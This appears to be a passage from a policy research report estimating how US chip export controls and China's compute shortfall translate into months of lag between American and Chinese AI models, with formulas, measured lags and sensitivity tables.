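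Rented capacity itself will provide a better test after 17 February. If the rule reaches 50% to 60% of the present pool, the range that matches the headline, Chinese companies should lose access to roughly 600,000 to 700,000 H100e. Licence decisions and a fall in DayOne's revenue from its largest customer would help show whether they had. Satellite images probably wouldn't, because a data centre's cooling fans keep running when another company takes over the lease.

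## From a compute gap to a capability gap

Export controls restrict chips, but governments care about what the resulting models can do. The usual shortcut is to express the compute gap in months and treat the result as the gap between the models. Applied to national compute totals, this method predicts gaps between American and Chinese models several times longer than those measured.

### The compute lag formula

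Suppose a leader's compute doubles every year and a follower has a quarter as much. The leader had that amount two doublings ago, so the follower trails by two years. For any steady growth rate:

Compute lag in years = log(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ log(leader's yearly growth factor)

The table applies this to the ratios and growth rates behind *AI 2027*. The lags are this report's own calculations and don't appear in the scenario or its supplements.

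| Leader's compute compared with the follower's | Growth of 2.25 times a year | Growth of 3.4 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 24 months | 16 months |
| 2 times | 10 months | 7 months |
| 1.5 times | 6 months | 4 months |

To convert a compute ratio into a lag, the ratio and the growth factor have to describe the same actor. The fivefold ratio compares countries, and Dean expects the world's stock to grow 2.25-fold a year, so with constant national shares China's lag is 24 months. His stock figures also give 24 months: China, with 15% of the world's compute, would have 6 million H100e at the end of 2026, about as much as the United States, with 75%, had at the end of 2024. The 3.4-fold growth is for the leading company, whose share of world compute is rising. A 16-month lag would be right if the best American project had five times the compute of the best Chinese one.

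The AI Futures Project expects a compute ratio of only 1.5–2 between the leading projects, which implies a lag of four to seven months, close to the three to six months in the scenario. Dean's quarterly figures imply a similar lag of four or five months. His Chinese project has about 11.7 million H100e at the end of 2027, close to the 12 million his leading company averages in the third quarter. Compute alone can therefore account for the lag in the scenario, even though China also steals methods and models in it.

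### Lag and delay

Compute lag compares China's compute with that of the United States, while compute delay, which ChinaTalk used for the remote access rule, compares it with what China would have had without a restriction.

With the AI Futures Project's 60% price premium, for example, Chinese companies could buy 1.6 times as much compute for the same money if there were no controls. If compute grows by a factor of 2.25 a year, the controls delay China by seven months. Without them, China would still trail the United States by 17 months, assuming that American purchases stayed the same.

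At 3.4-fold growth, the same shortfall amounts to four or five months between the leading projects, which is most of the lag between them. So the controls could explain most of that lag, which is the one that matters in the scenario, but less than a third of the national lag.

The six-month delay that ChinaTalk attributes to the remote access rule is also a delay in compute. Adding it to a measured seven-month gap between models to predict a thirteen-month gap would assume that each month of delay in compute puts models another month behind.

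### Effective compute and the spread of methods

A better training method can do the work of extra chips. Effective compute combines the two:

Effective compute = hardware compute × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is how much a developer gets out of each unit of compute, relative to a starting date. A new method that reaches the same test scores with half the compute doubles the developer's effective compute.

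Epoch AI's data show how large these gains can be. OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train and scores 126 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one scale. DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, took a fifth as many operations and scores 146.

Training compute can be a poor guide to capability even among models of the same age. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 and Alibaba released a version of its Qwen3 model. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 100 times as much compute to train, but the two models score 147 and 146, a difference well within the margin of error. Epoch labels its compute estimate for Grok 4 speculative, and the estimates leave out compute used for experiments and for training any stronger model whose answers helped to train Qwen3. These caveats probably don't explain the whole hundredfold difference.

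Chinese labs can also learn methods that American labs discovered, and vice versa. If methods take some time to spread, the lag becomes:

Capability lag = (log of compute ratio + years for methods to spread × log of yearly efficiency gain) ÷ (log of yearly compute growth + log of yearly efficiency gain)

Suppose the leader's compute grows 3.4-fold a year and its methods become three times as efficient each year (the threefold gain is invented for illustration).

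| Compute ratio | Methods spread at once | Methods take six months | Methods spread as slowly as the compute lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 1 | 8 months | 11 months | 16 months |
| 2 to 1 | 4 months | 6 months | 7 months |
| 1.5 to 1 | 2 months | 5 months | 4 months |

The last column matches the basic formula. Treating a compute lag as a capability lag therefore assumes that Chinese labs learn each method with the same delay as they get the chips. If methods spread faster, the capability gap is shorter, and distilling the leader's answers can shorten it further.

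### What labs use their compute for

Labs can also divide their compute differently between serving customers and developing models. Suppose an American lab has 2 million H100e and a Chinese lab has 1 million. If the American lab uses half of its compute to serve customers and the Chinese lab uses a fifth, they have 1 million and 800,000 left for developing models. The ratio falls from 2 to 1.25, and the compute lag falls from seven months to about two if compute grows 3.4-fold a year.

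These shares are invented, but Chinese AI companies do have fewer customers. *China's AI runs on American chips*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says that ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many a week. It also says that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Serving fewer customers leaves the Chinese companies more chips for other work, but also less money to buy chips in later years.

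A compute shortage can do more damage to experiments than to large training runs. Researchers use experiments to find out which ideas work before committing to a large run, so a lab could match a rival's training run and still improve more slowly afterwards. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that a lack of compute leaves researchers in Chinese labs less free to try new ideas.

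Training has changed too. Pre-training teaches a model from a huge body of text, and post-training then improves it at particular kinds of work, often by having it attempt many problems. SemiAnalysis, which Qian cites, estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together spent about 5% of their compute on post-training in early 2024 and projects that this share will reach 55% in late 2026, while pre-training falls from 67% to 7%. Generating attempts at problems is computationally closer to serving users than to pre-training, so memory speed probably matters more than it used to, and H100e, which ignores memory, is a less complete measure of what a lab needs.

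### The compute bottleneck argument

The AI Futures Project argues that having more researchers would do little to make up for a shortage of chips, even if methods matter so much. In the bottleneck model from its follow-up essay, 1,000 times as many researchers speed up progress only 25-fold, and a two- to fourfold Chinese advantage in researchers makes little difference.

The 25-fold figure comes from the project's own modelling, not from measurement. Even if it is right, the effect of a small advantage depends on the shape of the curve between 1 and 1,000.

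The constant power law used earlier gives a 1.4-fold speed-up from twice the researchers and a 1.9-fold speed-up from four times as many. Alternatively, some fixed part of the work, such as waiting for experiments to finish, may not get any faster with more people. If that part is 3.9% of the original time, a thousandfold workforce again speeds progress 25-fold. But twice the researchers would speed it 1.9-fold and four times as many 3.6-fold, because the bottleneck hardly matters until the workforce is very large. For a fourfold advantage to be negligible, extra researchers would have to add almost nothing at first and much more later, which seems odd for a bottleneck.

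The quality of the extra researchers weakens this objection, because it makes the increase in talent more than 1,000-fold. If the increase is 10,000-fold, the power law gives 1.3 to 1.6 times for a two- to fourfold advantage. That is smaller, but it still matters next to a compute lead of 1.5 to 2 times.

The project also points out that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on labour. Under a power law, a company that budgets efficiently spends on each input in proportion to its exponent. A 6 to 1 ratio would then mean that four times as many researchers speed up progress only 1.2-fold, which supports the project's conclusion. But a thousand times as many would speed it up only 2.7-fold, not 25-fold, so the budget is inconsistent with the model.

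Dean estimates that experiments took 4% of OpenAI's compute in 2024. At six dollars of compute per dollar of labour, that is 24 cents of experiments per dollar of labour, which would make labour the larger input to research. Counting training runs as research raises the figure to about $2.60, which would make compute the larger input.

The better reply is that China may not have a talent advantage in the leading labs. Qian reports that of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic, and she estimates that pay at Chinese labs is roughly an eighth of the American level. But 80,000 Hours says that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China and that more of them are staying there.

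### How automated research could widen a small gap

A lag of a few months matters more if progress speeds up during those months. Dean assumes that AI systems multiply the pace of AI research by 4 in the first quarter of 2027, 10 in the second, 50 in the third and 2,000 in the fourth.

A Chinese project that follows the same path exactly three months later would be 12 months of progress behind at the end of March, measured at the old human pace (3 × 4). It would be 30 months behind at the end of June and 150 months, or more than twelve years, behind at the end of September. The gap between the two projects' models grows this much even though the calendar lag stays at three months.

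When AIs do the research, a compute shortage also reduces the number of researchers. In the last quarter of 2027, Dean's leading company uses about 1 million H100e to run 600,000 copies of its AI researcher. A project with half of that compute could run only half as many copies at the same speed. Suppose research speed follows the power law above, and doubling both researchers and compute for experiments doubles the speed. Losing half of its compute then slows a lab of human researchers by about 30%, but it slows a lab of AI researchers by 50%, because that lab loses half of its researchers as well.

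Dean says this part of his forecast depends heavily on the very fast progress in the scenario, whose authors have since moved their dates back. The example also leaves out model theft, which would give the Chinese project much of the missing progress at once, but not the compute to run as many copies.

### Measured gaps between American and Chinese models

Researchers measure capability gaps in months by comparing models' test scores and release dates. For each day since 2023, Epoch AI takes the Chinese model with the highest score so far on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and finds how long it has been since the leading American model scored the same or lower. Epoch treats scores within one point as equal. The lag averages seven months and ranges from four to fourteen. The longest lag came in May 2024, when a Chinese model passed GPT-4 for the first time.

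Those data end in December 2025, when no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3 of April 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, has since passed o3 comfortably. In Epoch AI's later scores, K2.6 falls between two American models from mid-November 2025, which puts it about five months behind.

Epoch AI has also compared closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so this is a close substitute for comparing countries. From January to May 2026, the best open models trailed by an average of four months. The method is lenient, because it counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5% of simulations of the measurement error. If the open model must actually score higher, the lag is six months. The fall from seven months to four therefore comes mostly from the change of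 method and doesn't show that China caught up.

The choice of tests matters just as much. DeepSeek's own results put its V4 Pro model about two months behind the frontier. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put the same model about eight months behind. CAISI estimated every model's ability and every task's difficulty together, much as examiners do with students and exam questions. It committed to its tests in advance and included some that aren't public.

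V4 Pro nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on high-school mathematics competition problems, but it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on CAISI's private test of converting software between programming languages. Epoch AI warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to improve scores on public ones.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the cyber skills of open-weight and closed models. On 70 short tasks, V4 Pro was comparable to a closed model released five months earlier, and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was comparable to closed models released four months earlier. The institute also tested the models on a simulated company network, where a full attack involves 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that test, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released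 almost seven months before it.

The institute had found a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025, so the gap in cyber skills appears to have narrowed. The institute warns against applying the result to other skills or assuming that open models will match the newest closed models' large jump in April. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) later found Moonshot's July model significantly less capable than the most recent closed models.

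Comparisons from the autumn of 2026 seem to contradict one another. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's calculation that the best Chinese model trailed by 3% on the LiveBench test (81.1 points to 83.4), down from 15% earlier in the year. But on an index from the firm Artificial Analysis, the gap in late November was 28%, based on the scores that Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) gives for the best Chinese model (47 points) and the best American one (65).

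New American models had come out in between, and Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method. More importantly, a three per cent difference in score could mean a lag of a month on a test where scores rise quickly or a year on one where they barely change. The estimates in months are much closer together.

| Comparison | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, best Chinese model | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average |
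| Epoch AI, best open model | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter method |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 8 months |
| UK AISI, open models on cyber tasks | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| 80,000 Hours, dozens of tests | Late 2026 | 6.5 months |
| Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, as reported by Tom's Hardware | Autumn 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Tom's Hardware also mentions a projected gap of up to nine months, which assumes that American companies succeed in restricting distillation. All the measured lags cover only models released or made available for testing. American labs sometimes hold back their best models, so the true gap is probably somewhat longer.

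### Testing the conversion

Even low estimates of the American compute advantage predict a much longer lag than the four to eight months measured. According to Epoch AI's imports data, the United States has 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 and China has about 10%, a ratio of roughly 7 to 1. 80,000 Hours puts the advantage at about 16 to 1. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If American compute grew at the same rate, the basic formula gives a lag of 22 months for the lower ratio and 30 for the higher one. The longest measured lag is about a third of the lower prediction.

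The capability gap also hasn't grown as the formula predicts. If the compute advantage rose from 5 to 1 in 2024 to at least 7 to 1 in 2026, the gap should have grown by four months or more, but most measurements are still around six or seven months. This evidence is weaker because the ratios come from different sources and chips take time to install and use, so models trained on the chips of 2026 may not appear until 2027.

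For a new restriction, it makes more sense to start from the measured gap and estimate the change. Suppose the restriction delays Chinese compute by six months, with that compute growing 2.25-fold a year and methods again becoming three times as efficient each year. If Chinese labs keep getting new methods at the old pace, their models fall only about two and a half months further behind. If the shortage also delays their progress on methods by six months, the models fall a full six months further behind. The actual delay depends largely on how much Chinese labs rely on their own experiments, which the national chip count doesn't measure.

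### The compute of a single project

One response to the mismatch is the AI Futures Project's view that a single project's compute matters more than national totals. This is why China can narrow the gap in *AI 2027* by pooling its chips.

However, the measured gap of about half a year exists without such a pool. In 2025 the AI Futures Project put DeepSeek at barely 1% of the world's advanced compute, which would have been about 200,000 H100e at the end of that year. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had about 1.7 million by then, after growing about fourfold a year. The formula puts DeepSeek 18 months behind OpenAI in compute, over twice the lag that CAISI measured for DeepSeek's model the following spring. So the scenario's three to six months may look accurate today for a different reason than the one given in the scenario.

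Among US labs, compute doesn't predict model rankings very well either. Epoch AI estimates that Meta owned 2.3 million H100e at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI was renting, but Meta used much of it to choose which posts and advertisements to show. Anthropic had less compute than OpenAI but had the top model on the Artificial Analysis index by November 2026.

Absolute compute is more useful for estimating when a project can reach a particular level of capability. Dean projects that Agent-1, a model in *AI 2027*, takes 4 × 10²⁷ operations to train between July 2025 and February 2026. On his assumptions, a project with 1 million H100e could do that in a year with 40% of its compute. ChinaTalk estimates that China had 3.6 million H100e suitable for frontier training in November 2026, so a project with just over a quarter of this could train such a model, whether the United States had seven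 times as much compute or sixteen. Better methods also reduce the compute needed for the same capability, so a project whose chip supply had stopped growing could still get there later.

The national ratio matters more when the outcome depends on staying ahead, as it does between attackers and defenders in cybersecurity, or on how many copies of a model each side can run. A Chinese project might train a model as good as an American one but have only enough chips to run a tenth as many copies.

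## How far the results move when the assumptions change

The compute lag formula can also show how much an assumption matters. If two estimates of China's compute differ, the lags they imply differ by:

Change in lag in years = log(higher estimate ÷ lower estimate) ÷ log(leader's yearly growth factor)

America's compute cancels out, so a forecaster can test assumptions about China without estimating how far ahead the United States is. The results below are this report's own calculations from published figures. They assume that the leader's compute triples each year, as Epoch AI estimates the world's stock did in 2025. The table also shows Dean's 2.25-fold growth for comparison. The results cover only compute. If methods also improve threefold a year and spread immediately, the lag between models changes by half as much.

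### One assumption at a time

Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e of compute had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate is about a third of China's total compute, which leaves about 1.3 million H100e from other sources. Adding the smuggled compute to that gives China 1.59 million H100e at the low end and 2.9 million at the high end, or 1.8 times as much. If compute grows threefold a year, that difference changes the lag by about 6.5 months.

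The other rows of the table use the same method. The rows for rented, Chinese-made and legally bought chips each change one channel in ChinaTalk's April count and hold the rest fixed.

| Assumption | Values compared | Difference in China's compute | Change in lag at 3x growth | Change in lag at 2.25x growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of China's compute devoted to advanced AI | 20% and 90% | 4.5 times | 16 months | 22 months |
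| Part of China's chips in use (demand-side estimate) | 30% and 10% | 3 times | 12 months | 16 months |
| China's share of world compute, by which chips count | 5% and 14% | 2.8 times | 11 months | 15 months |
| Power share mistaken for a performance share | 5% and 11.5% | 2.3 times | 9 months | 12 months |
| Part of China's compute devoted to advanced AI | 40% and 90% | 2.25 times | 9 months | 12 months |
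| Smuggled chips | 290,000 and 1.6 million | 1.8 times | 6.5 months | 9 months |
| Rented chips | 600,000 and 1.8 million | 1.5 times | 4 months | 6 months |
| Chinese-made chips | 560,000 and 1.1 million | 1.2 times | 2 months | 3 months |
| Legally bought chips | 395,000 and 570,000 | 1.06 times | Under 1 month | 1 month |

The percentages affect the results most because they multiply all of China's compute, while an error in one supply channel affects only part of it. The high estimate for smuggling is 5.5 times the low one, but using it makes China's stock only 1.8 times as large. A percentage with the same 5.5-fold range would change the lag by nearly 19 months.

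The 16 months in the top row mostly reflect a change that Dean expects, from 20%, one of his two figures for 2024, to 90%, his figure for 2027. Using 40% instead of 20% for 2024 changes that year's lag by more than seven months. Dean gives no range for the 90%. If the true figure in 2027 were 60%, the Chinese project would be about four and a half months further behind than he assumes.

Forecasters can avoid two of the other large differences by checking definitions. The 5% share is lower than the 14% share because it leaves out smuggled chips, rented chips and chips from smaller Chinese makers. Europe 2031 uses 11.5% as a figure for electrical power, and a forecaster who mistook it for a share of processing performance would place China nine months closer to the United States than it is.

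A similar mistake is to compare the chips one country has bought with those another is running. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of these were operating if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. Comparing all the chips China has bought with only the American chips in operation would understate China's lag by roughly two to six months.

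Slower growth lengthens every change in the table by the same 35%, so it doesn't affect the ranking. If the leader is a single company, its compute may grow faster. OpenAI's compute has grown about fourfold a year, and at that rate the changes would be a fifth shorter than at threefold growth.

Growth also affects the lag itself, and the effect is larger when the two sides are further apart. Epoch AI suggests that current spending is consistent with two- to threefold growth in world computing capacity. If the United States has ten times China's compute, the lag is 25 months with threefold growth and 40 months with twofold growth. For two projects whose compute differs by a factor of two, the same change in growth lengthens the lag only from about eight months to twelve. Growth is therefore one of the main uncertainties when comparing countries, but it matters less when comparing leading projects.

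### Published rankings and ranges

ChinaTalk ranks the inputs to its model of the remote access rule and puts the rule's effective reach first. For China's total compute, rather than this one policy, it names remote access and smuggling as the main uncertainties and calls remote access "the mother of all uncertainties".

In the table, smuggling changes the lag by 6.5 months and renting by only about four, largely because the smuggling row leaves rented chips out of China's compute. If China also rents 1 million H100e, Epoch AI's smuggling range changes the lag by 4.5 months, almost the same as renting. Which of the two ranks higher depends on small choices about what to include, so it would be unwise to read much into the order.

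An input can also rank higher because its range is more cautious. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives limits of 670,000 and 9 million H100e. Moving from one limit to the other would change the lag by 16 months, as much as the top row of the table. The upper limit is the amount cloud providers could have spare, so most of those 16 months reflect how little the evidence rules out. According to the same article, even a modest share of American cloud compute could be adding over 60% to China's compute, which would shorten the lag by five months.

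Epoch AI says the detection rate for diverted chips is the biggest source of uncertainty in its diversion estimate. In the earlier reconstruction of that estimate, lowering the rate from 80% to 10% changes the lag by about seven months, slightly more than the full width of Epoch AI's final range.

The median detection rate of about 25% is based on estimates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). Using 33% would lengthen the lag by less than a month, but the result would change a lot if chip smuggling were much easier or harder to detect than tax evasion and corporate fraud.

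Estimates of Chinese chip production differ widely, but the choice of estimate changes the lag only modestly. Phillips-Robins and Tan report that the Trump administration thought Huawei could make 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, while SemiAnalysis said about 800,000. Even if the roughly 600,000 disputed chips were all 910Cs, they would add up to 480,000 H100e, which changes the lag by about two months using ChinaTalk's total.

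Phillips-Robins and Tan also warn that mistakes in counting China's compute can affect policy for years, because chips keep working. DeepSeek, for example, probably trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips imported before the controls tightened in 2023. How long an error lasts in a forecast depends on the method. Suppose China has 1.4 million H100e but a forecaster believes it has 2 million. If the forecaster multiplies the stock by a growth rate each year, the error stays at four months of lag indefinitely. If the forecaster instead adds 2.5 million H100e of correctly counted new chips, the error falls to about a month and a half after one year. A bad starting figure can therefore matter less over time in a bottom-up forecast, if the later figures are better.

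Several of these forecasts include ranges. Epoch AI gives them for smuggling and Huawei's output, and ChinaTalk gives one for each supply channel. Phillips-Robins and Tan put the ratio of American to Chinese compute between 9 and 12, and the difference between those two figures corresponds to only about three months of lag.

Dean and Europe 2031 give single figures for China's share, so anyone simulating their forecasts has to invent ranges. Dean labels his estimates of how compute is distributed "Uncertain but informed". He checks his starting figures for four American companies against Epoch AI ranges whose upper ends are about four times their lower ends, but he doesn't carry that uncertainty into his projections.

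### Assumptions that move together

Changing one assumption while holding the others fixed is misleading when a policy affects several at once. If stricter enforcement cuts smuggling, Chinese companies may rent more chips abroad and spend more on domestic ones. *The economics of compute export controls*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the general reason that the larger the gap a trade barrier creates between foreign and domestic prices, the more there is to gain by getting around it.

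Nvidia's H20 provides some evidence that smuggling rises when legal sales are blocked. Epoch AI cites a Financial Times report that over $1 billion worth of chips reached China illegally between April and July 2025, while the US was blocking H20 sales. Demand on the grey market appeared to fall after the US lifted the restrictions in July. China then restricted H20 imports, and Epoch AI couldn't tell whether smuggling had recovered. A forecaster who removed the H20 from China's legal imports without raising the estimate of smuggling would have overstated the effect of the US ban.

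The joint case below starts from the Institute for Progress's forecast that China will have access to 8.8 million H100e in 2027. About 2.8 million of that is rented, and up to 2.5 million is smuggled. The policies and responses are invented:

- A crackdown on smuggling stops 1 million H100e.
- A limit on renting stops half of the rented compute, or 1.4 million.
- If only one of these policies is in force, Chinese companies replace half of what they lose through the other channel.
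- If both are in force, companies can't switch between the channels.
- Chinese factories produce an extra 100,000 H100e in response to each policy.

| Case | China's compute (million H100e) | Increase in lag at 3x growth |
|---|---|---|
| Neither policy | 8.8 | None |
| Smuggling crackdown, no responses | 7.8 | 1.3 months |
| Smuggling crackdown, with responses | 8.4 | 0.5 months |
| Rental limit, no responses | 7.4 | 1.9 months |
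| Rental limit, with responses | 8.2 | 0.8 months |
| Both policies, with responses | 6.6 | 3.1 months |

With companies' responses included, the two policies together increase the lag by 3.1 months, more than twice the sum of their separate effects, because each policy closes the route companies would have used to get around the other. Testing each policy without responses and adding the results gives 3.2 months, almost the same as the combined effect, but the separate results overstate the effect of either policy alone by a factor of about two and a half.

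In ChinaTalk's delay model, stopping half of China's rented compute causes a delay of over five months, compared with 1.9 months here. One reason is that ChinaTalk's model counts only clusters large enough for frontier training, where rented chips make up a bigger share.

American compute can also change, because chips sold to China may come out of American purchases. The Institute for Progress (IFP) adds that Americans could end up with fewer chips if Chinese cloud companies used the B30A, a Blackwell chip that Nvidia designed for China, to take customers from American cloud companies. The change in American compute usually has a small effect on the lag. In the earlier example of a blocked sale of 1 million H100e, China's loss lengthens the lag by 4.4 months, and sending the chips to American buyers adds another 0.6 months.

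The spread in the results also depends on whether errors are correlated. ChinaTalk in effect assumes that the errors in its four channels move together when it gives a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e for China's compute. That range corresponds to an 11-month spread in the lag, compared with 6.5 months if the errors were independent. The spread could be narrower still for chips that analysts know left the factory but can't locate, because a chip that isn't in a Malaysian data centre may well be in China, so the errors would partly offset each other.

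Epoch AI's model of smuggled chips on sale in China simulates 2025 in three parts, before, during and after the H20 ban, and applies one shared random shock to all three so that their errors don't cancel out. The shock typically raises or lowers the whole year's sales by a factor of about 1.6. Forecasters who combine estimates of smuggling, renting and domestic production could do the same, with one shared factor for Chinese demand for chips and another for how strictly Washington enforces the rules.

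### The date of decisive AI progress

Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm, argues that the case for export controls depends on when transformative AI arrives. If it comes within five years, American labs can use their compute advantage while it lasts. If it takes another decade, the controls may speed up China's chip industry and weaken American chipmakers.

To see how much the date can matter, suppose new restrictions stop half of the American-designed chips that Chinese companies would otherwise use. The Institute for Progress expects American-designed chips to provide about 65% of China's compute in 2027. The 2035 figures for China's chips and for growth are invented.

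| | 2027 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| American-designed share of China's compute | 65% | 20% |
| Compute lost if restrictions stop half of it | 32% | 10% |
| Leader's yearly growth | 3 times | 1.5 times |
| Increase in compute lag | 4 months | 3 months |
| Extra Chinese-made compute needed to replace the loss | 93% | 12.5% |

The loss of compute is less than a third as large in 2035, but the increase in the lag barely falls, because slower growth makes every lost percentage point take longer to recover. Months are therefore a poor unit for comparing the controls' effects at different dates. The percentage of compute lost is better, especially for comparing how many copies of a model each side can run.

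The last row supports Contrary Research's argument. To offset the restrictions in 2027, China would need almost twice as many domestic chips, which its factories couldn't produce in time because some equipment orders take two years to arrive. By 2035 an extra eighth would be enough, and companies would have had years to build the factories. But the controls backfire only if they cause that extra production. China's drive to make its own chips doesn't seem to depend much on what the US allows, and the American controls on lithography machines and memory slow it down. The argument is therefore stronger against controls on chips than against controls on chipmaking equipment.

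Del Sozzo and colleagues say that export controls have rarely stopped technology from spreading in the long run, and they find little evidence that the performance gap from the chip controls will last. Epoch AI, however, expects the gap to widen over the next few years. Nvidia's B300 has almost seven times the peak performance of Huawei's Ascend 950, and Epoch AI expects the difference between the companies' best chips to reach about 17.5 times in 2027. It thinks Huawei will remain three to four years behind until at least 2030. Epoch AI's forecast is more useful for this decade because it uses the companies' plans, but those plans don't extend to 2035, so the historical argument is more useful for that year.

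Which assumption matters most also depends on the year. Epoch AI compares Nvidia's output with what Huawei could produce using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Memory supply explains about four-fifths of the gap in 2026 and about half in 2028, measured on a logarithmic scale. The rest comes from differences in how much computing power the companies' chips provide per unit of memory. More Chinese memory would therefore narrow the gap less in 2028 than in 2026.

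Domestic production is near the bottom of the first table but could be near the top by 2030. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1 million H100e in 2028 with Chinese memory, but in Epoch's optimistic case Huawei makes 12 to 18 million in 2030. If China also gets 10 million H100e from other sources in 2030 (an invented figure), its new compute that year would be 11 million H100e with Huawei's output at the 2028 level, or 25 million at the middle of the optimistic range. That difference changes the lag by nine months at threefold annual growth, compared with two months for today's uncertainty about Chinese production.

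Growth in the leading labs' compute will probably slow. In an illustration from Epoch AI, two leading labs together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs every year while the world's total triples. They would have about 80% within five years, after which their compute could grow little faster than the world's.

Europe 2031 projects that growth in the world's compute will slow to 1.25-fold a year by 2031. At that rate, the lag formula puts a country with a tenth of the leader's compute more than ten years behind, which is far too long because the leader grew much faster in earlier years. If the leader's share of world compute stays constant, the follower in 2031 has as much compute as the leader had when the world's data centres totalled 37 GW. Europe 2031's figures put that in 2026, so the lag is about five years. Once growth starts to slow, no single growth rate gives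 the right lag, so forecasters need to read it from the actual path of the leader's compute.

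## Substitution and other responses the shock leaves out

A forecaster who lowers the compute figure for China and changes nothing else assumes that Chinese labs carry on as before with fewer chips. The labs could instead look for methods that need less compute, copy American models or move their work to Chinese chips, and their government could pay for chip factories and put pressure on Washington. Some of these responses can offset lost compute within months. Chip factories take years to build, but they could in principle leave China with more compute than it would have had without the control.

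### Efficiency under scarcity

DeepSeek is the usual example of a lab that made up for scarce chips with better methods. According to The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, the lab got competitive results from Nvidia's H800s partly by improving how data moved between them. *Silent Saboteurs* (Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 came out four months after OpenAI's o1 and cost about 4% as much to use.

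DeepSeek's willingness to lose money can't explain most of that difference, because the cloud company Nebius charged only slightly more than DeepSeek to run the same model. Nebius charged $2.40 per million tokens (pieces of text) of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. OpenAI's profit explains some of the difference. If its gross margin was 50% to 75%, as Goujon and colleagues assume, o1 would have cost OpenAI $15 to $30 per million output tokens to run, or about 6 to 12 times Nebius's price.

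Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) make a similar case in *Whack-a-Chip*, citing Tencent's use of H20s for its Hunyuan-Large model. They argue that efficiency gains have eroded the advantage the controls initially gave the United States. But the H20 was legal to export to China at the time, so Tencent's success also depended on a useful chip that the controls didn't cover.

Neither example shows that scarcity caused the efficiency. Labs with plenty of chips also benefit from more efficient training, and DeepSeek calls its limited access to chips a significant impediment. A model of the controls should include only the extra efficiency that the controls caused, which nobody has measured.

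In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) asks how much compute researchers need to find better methods. He lists 36 improvements to pre-training that went into Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he uses the original paper to estimate the total operations its experiments took and the combined speed of the chips they ran on. He can then count how many improvements would have fit under any given limit.

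A limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the algorithmic innovations Barnett studied, as would a limit equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. The experiments behind the transformer, the design that nearly all language models use, ran on eight older chips that together had less than a tenth of the speed of one H100. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that rival countries probably already have enough hardware for current research.

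His test fits a cap on individual researchers better than it fits an export control. If his trend continued to 2028, the median improvement would need about 1,000 H100s, which any large Chinese lab could assemble. The controls reduce the number of experiments China can run at once. In his data, the hardware used for each improvement has grown 2.14-fold a year. If China's compute grew only 1.6-fold a year, as one reading of ChinaTalk's delay model suggests, the number of these experiments it could run at once would fall by a quarter every year.

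Barnett also acknowledges that papers leave out failed experiments, so his figures understate the compute the research used. But researchers with fewer chips would probably run smaller tests and stop them sooner, so a cap would block less than his count suggests. He covers only pre-training, which makes up a shrinking share of leading labs' compute use.

The standard reply to the efficiency argument is that a better method also helps the side with more chips. Goujon and colleagues expect American labs to adopt DeepSeek's techniques and build bigger models with them. A method that doubles both countries' efficiency leaves the ratio of their effective compute unchanged. If only the Chinese lab has the method, and the leader's chips and methods each improve threefold a year, the doubling equals just under four months of the leader's progress (log 2 ÷ log 9 = 0.32 years). That advantage disappears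 once American labs copy the method, which is easy when DeepSeek publishes it.

The reply doesn't work for a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help with a cyberattack, because better methods keep reducing the compute needed to reach it. Suppose a control halved China's compute and the stock then never grew again. If better methods cut the compute needed to a third each year, China would still reach that level less than eight months later than with the full stock.

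A model can represent efficiency caused by scarcity with one extra term:

Effective compute = compute with the control × (compute without it ÷ compute with it)^r

The value of r ranges from 0, where labs recover none of the loss, to 1, where they recover all of it. If the control halves China's compute and r is 0.25, effective compute falls by 40% instead of 50%. For comparisons with the United States, r should shrink over time as American labs adopt the same methods.

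### Distillation and stolen weights

A lab that trains its model on the outputs of a rival's model skips many of the experiments the rival needed to learn how to produce them. This can bring the lab's best model closer to the frontier without more chips.

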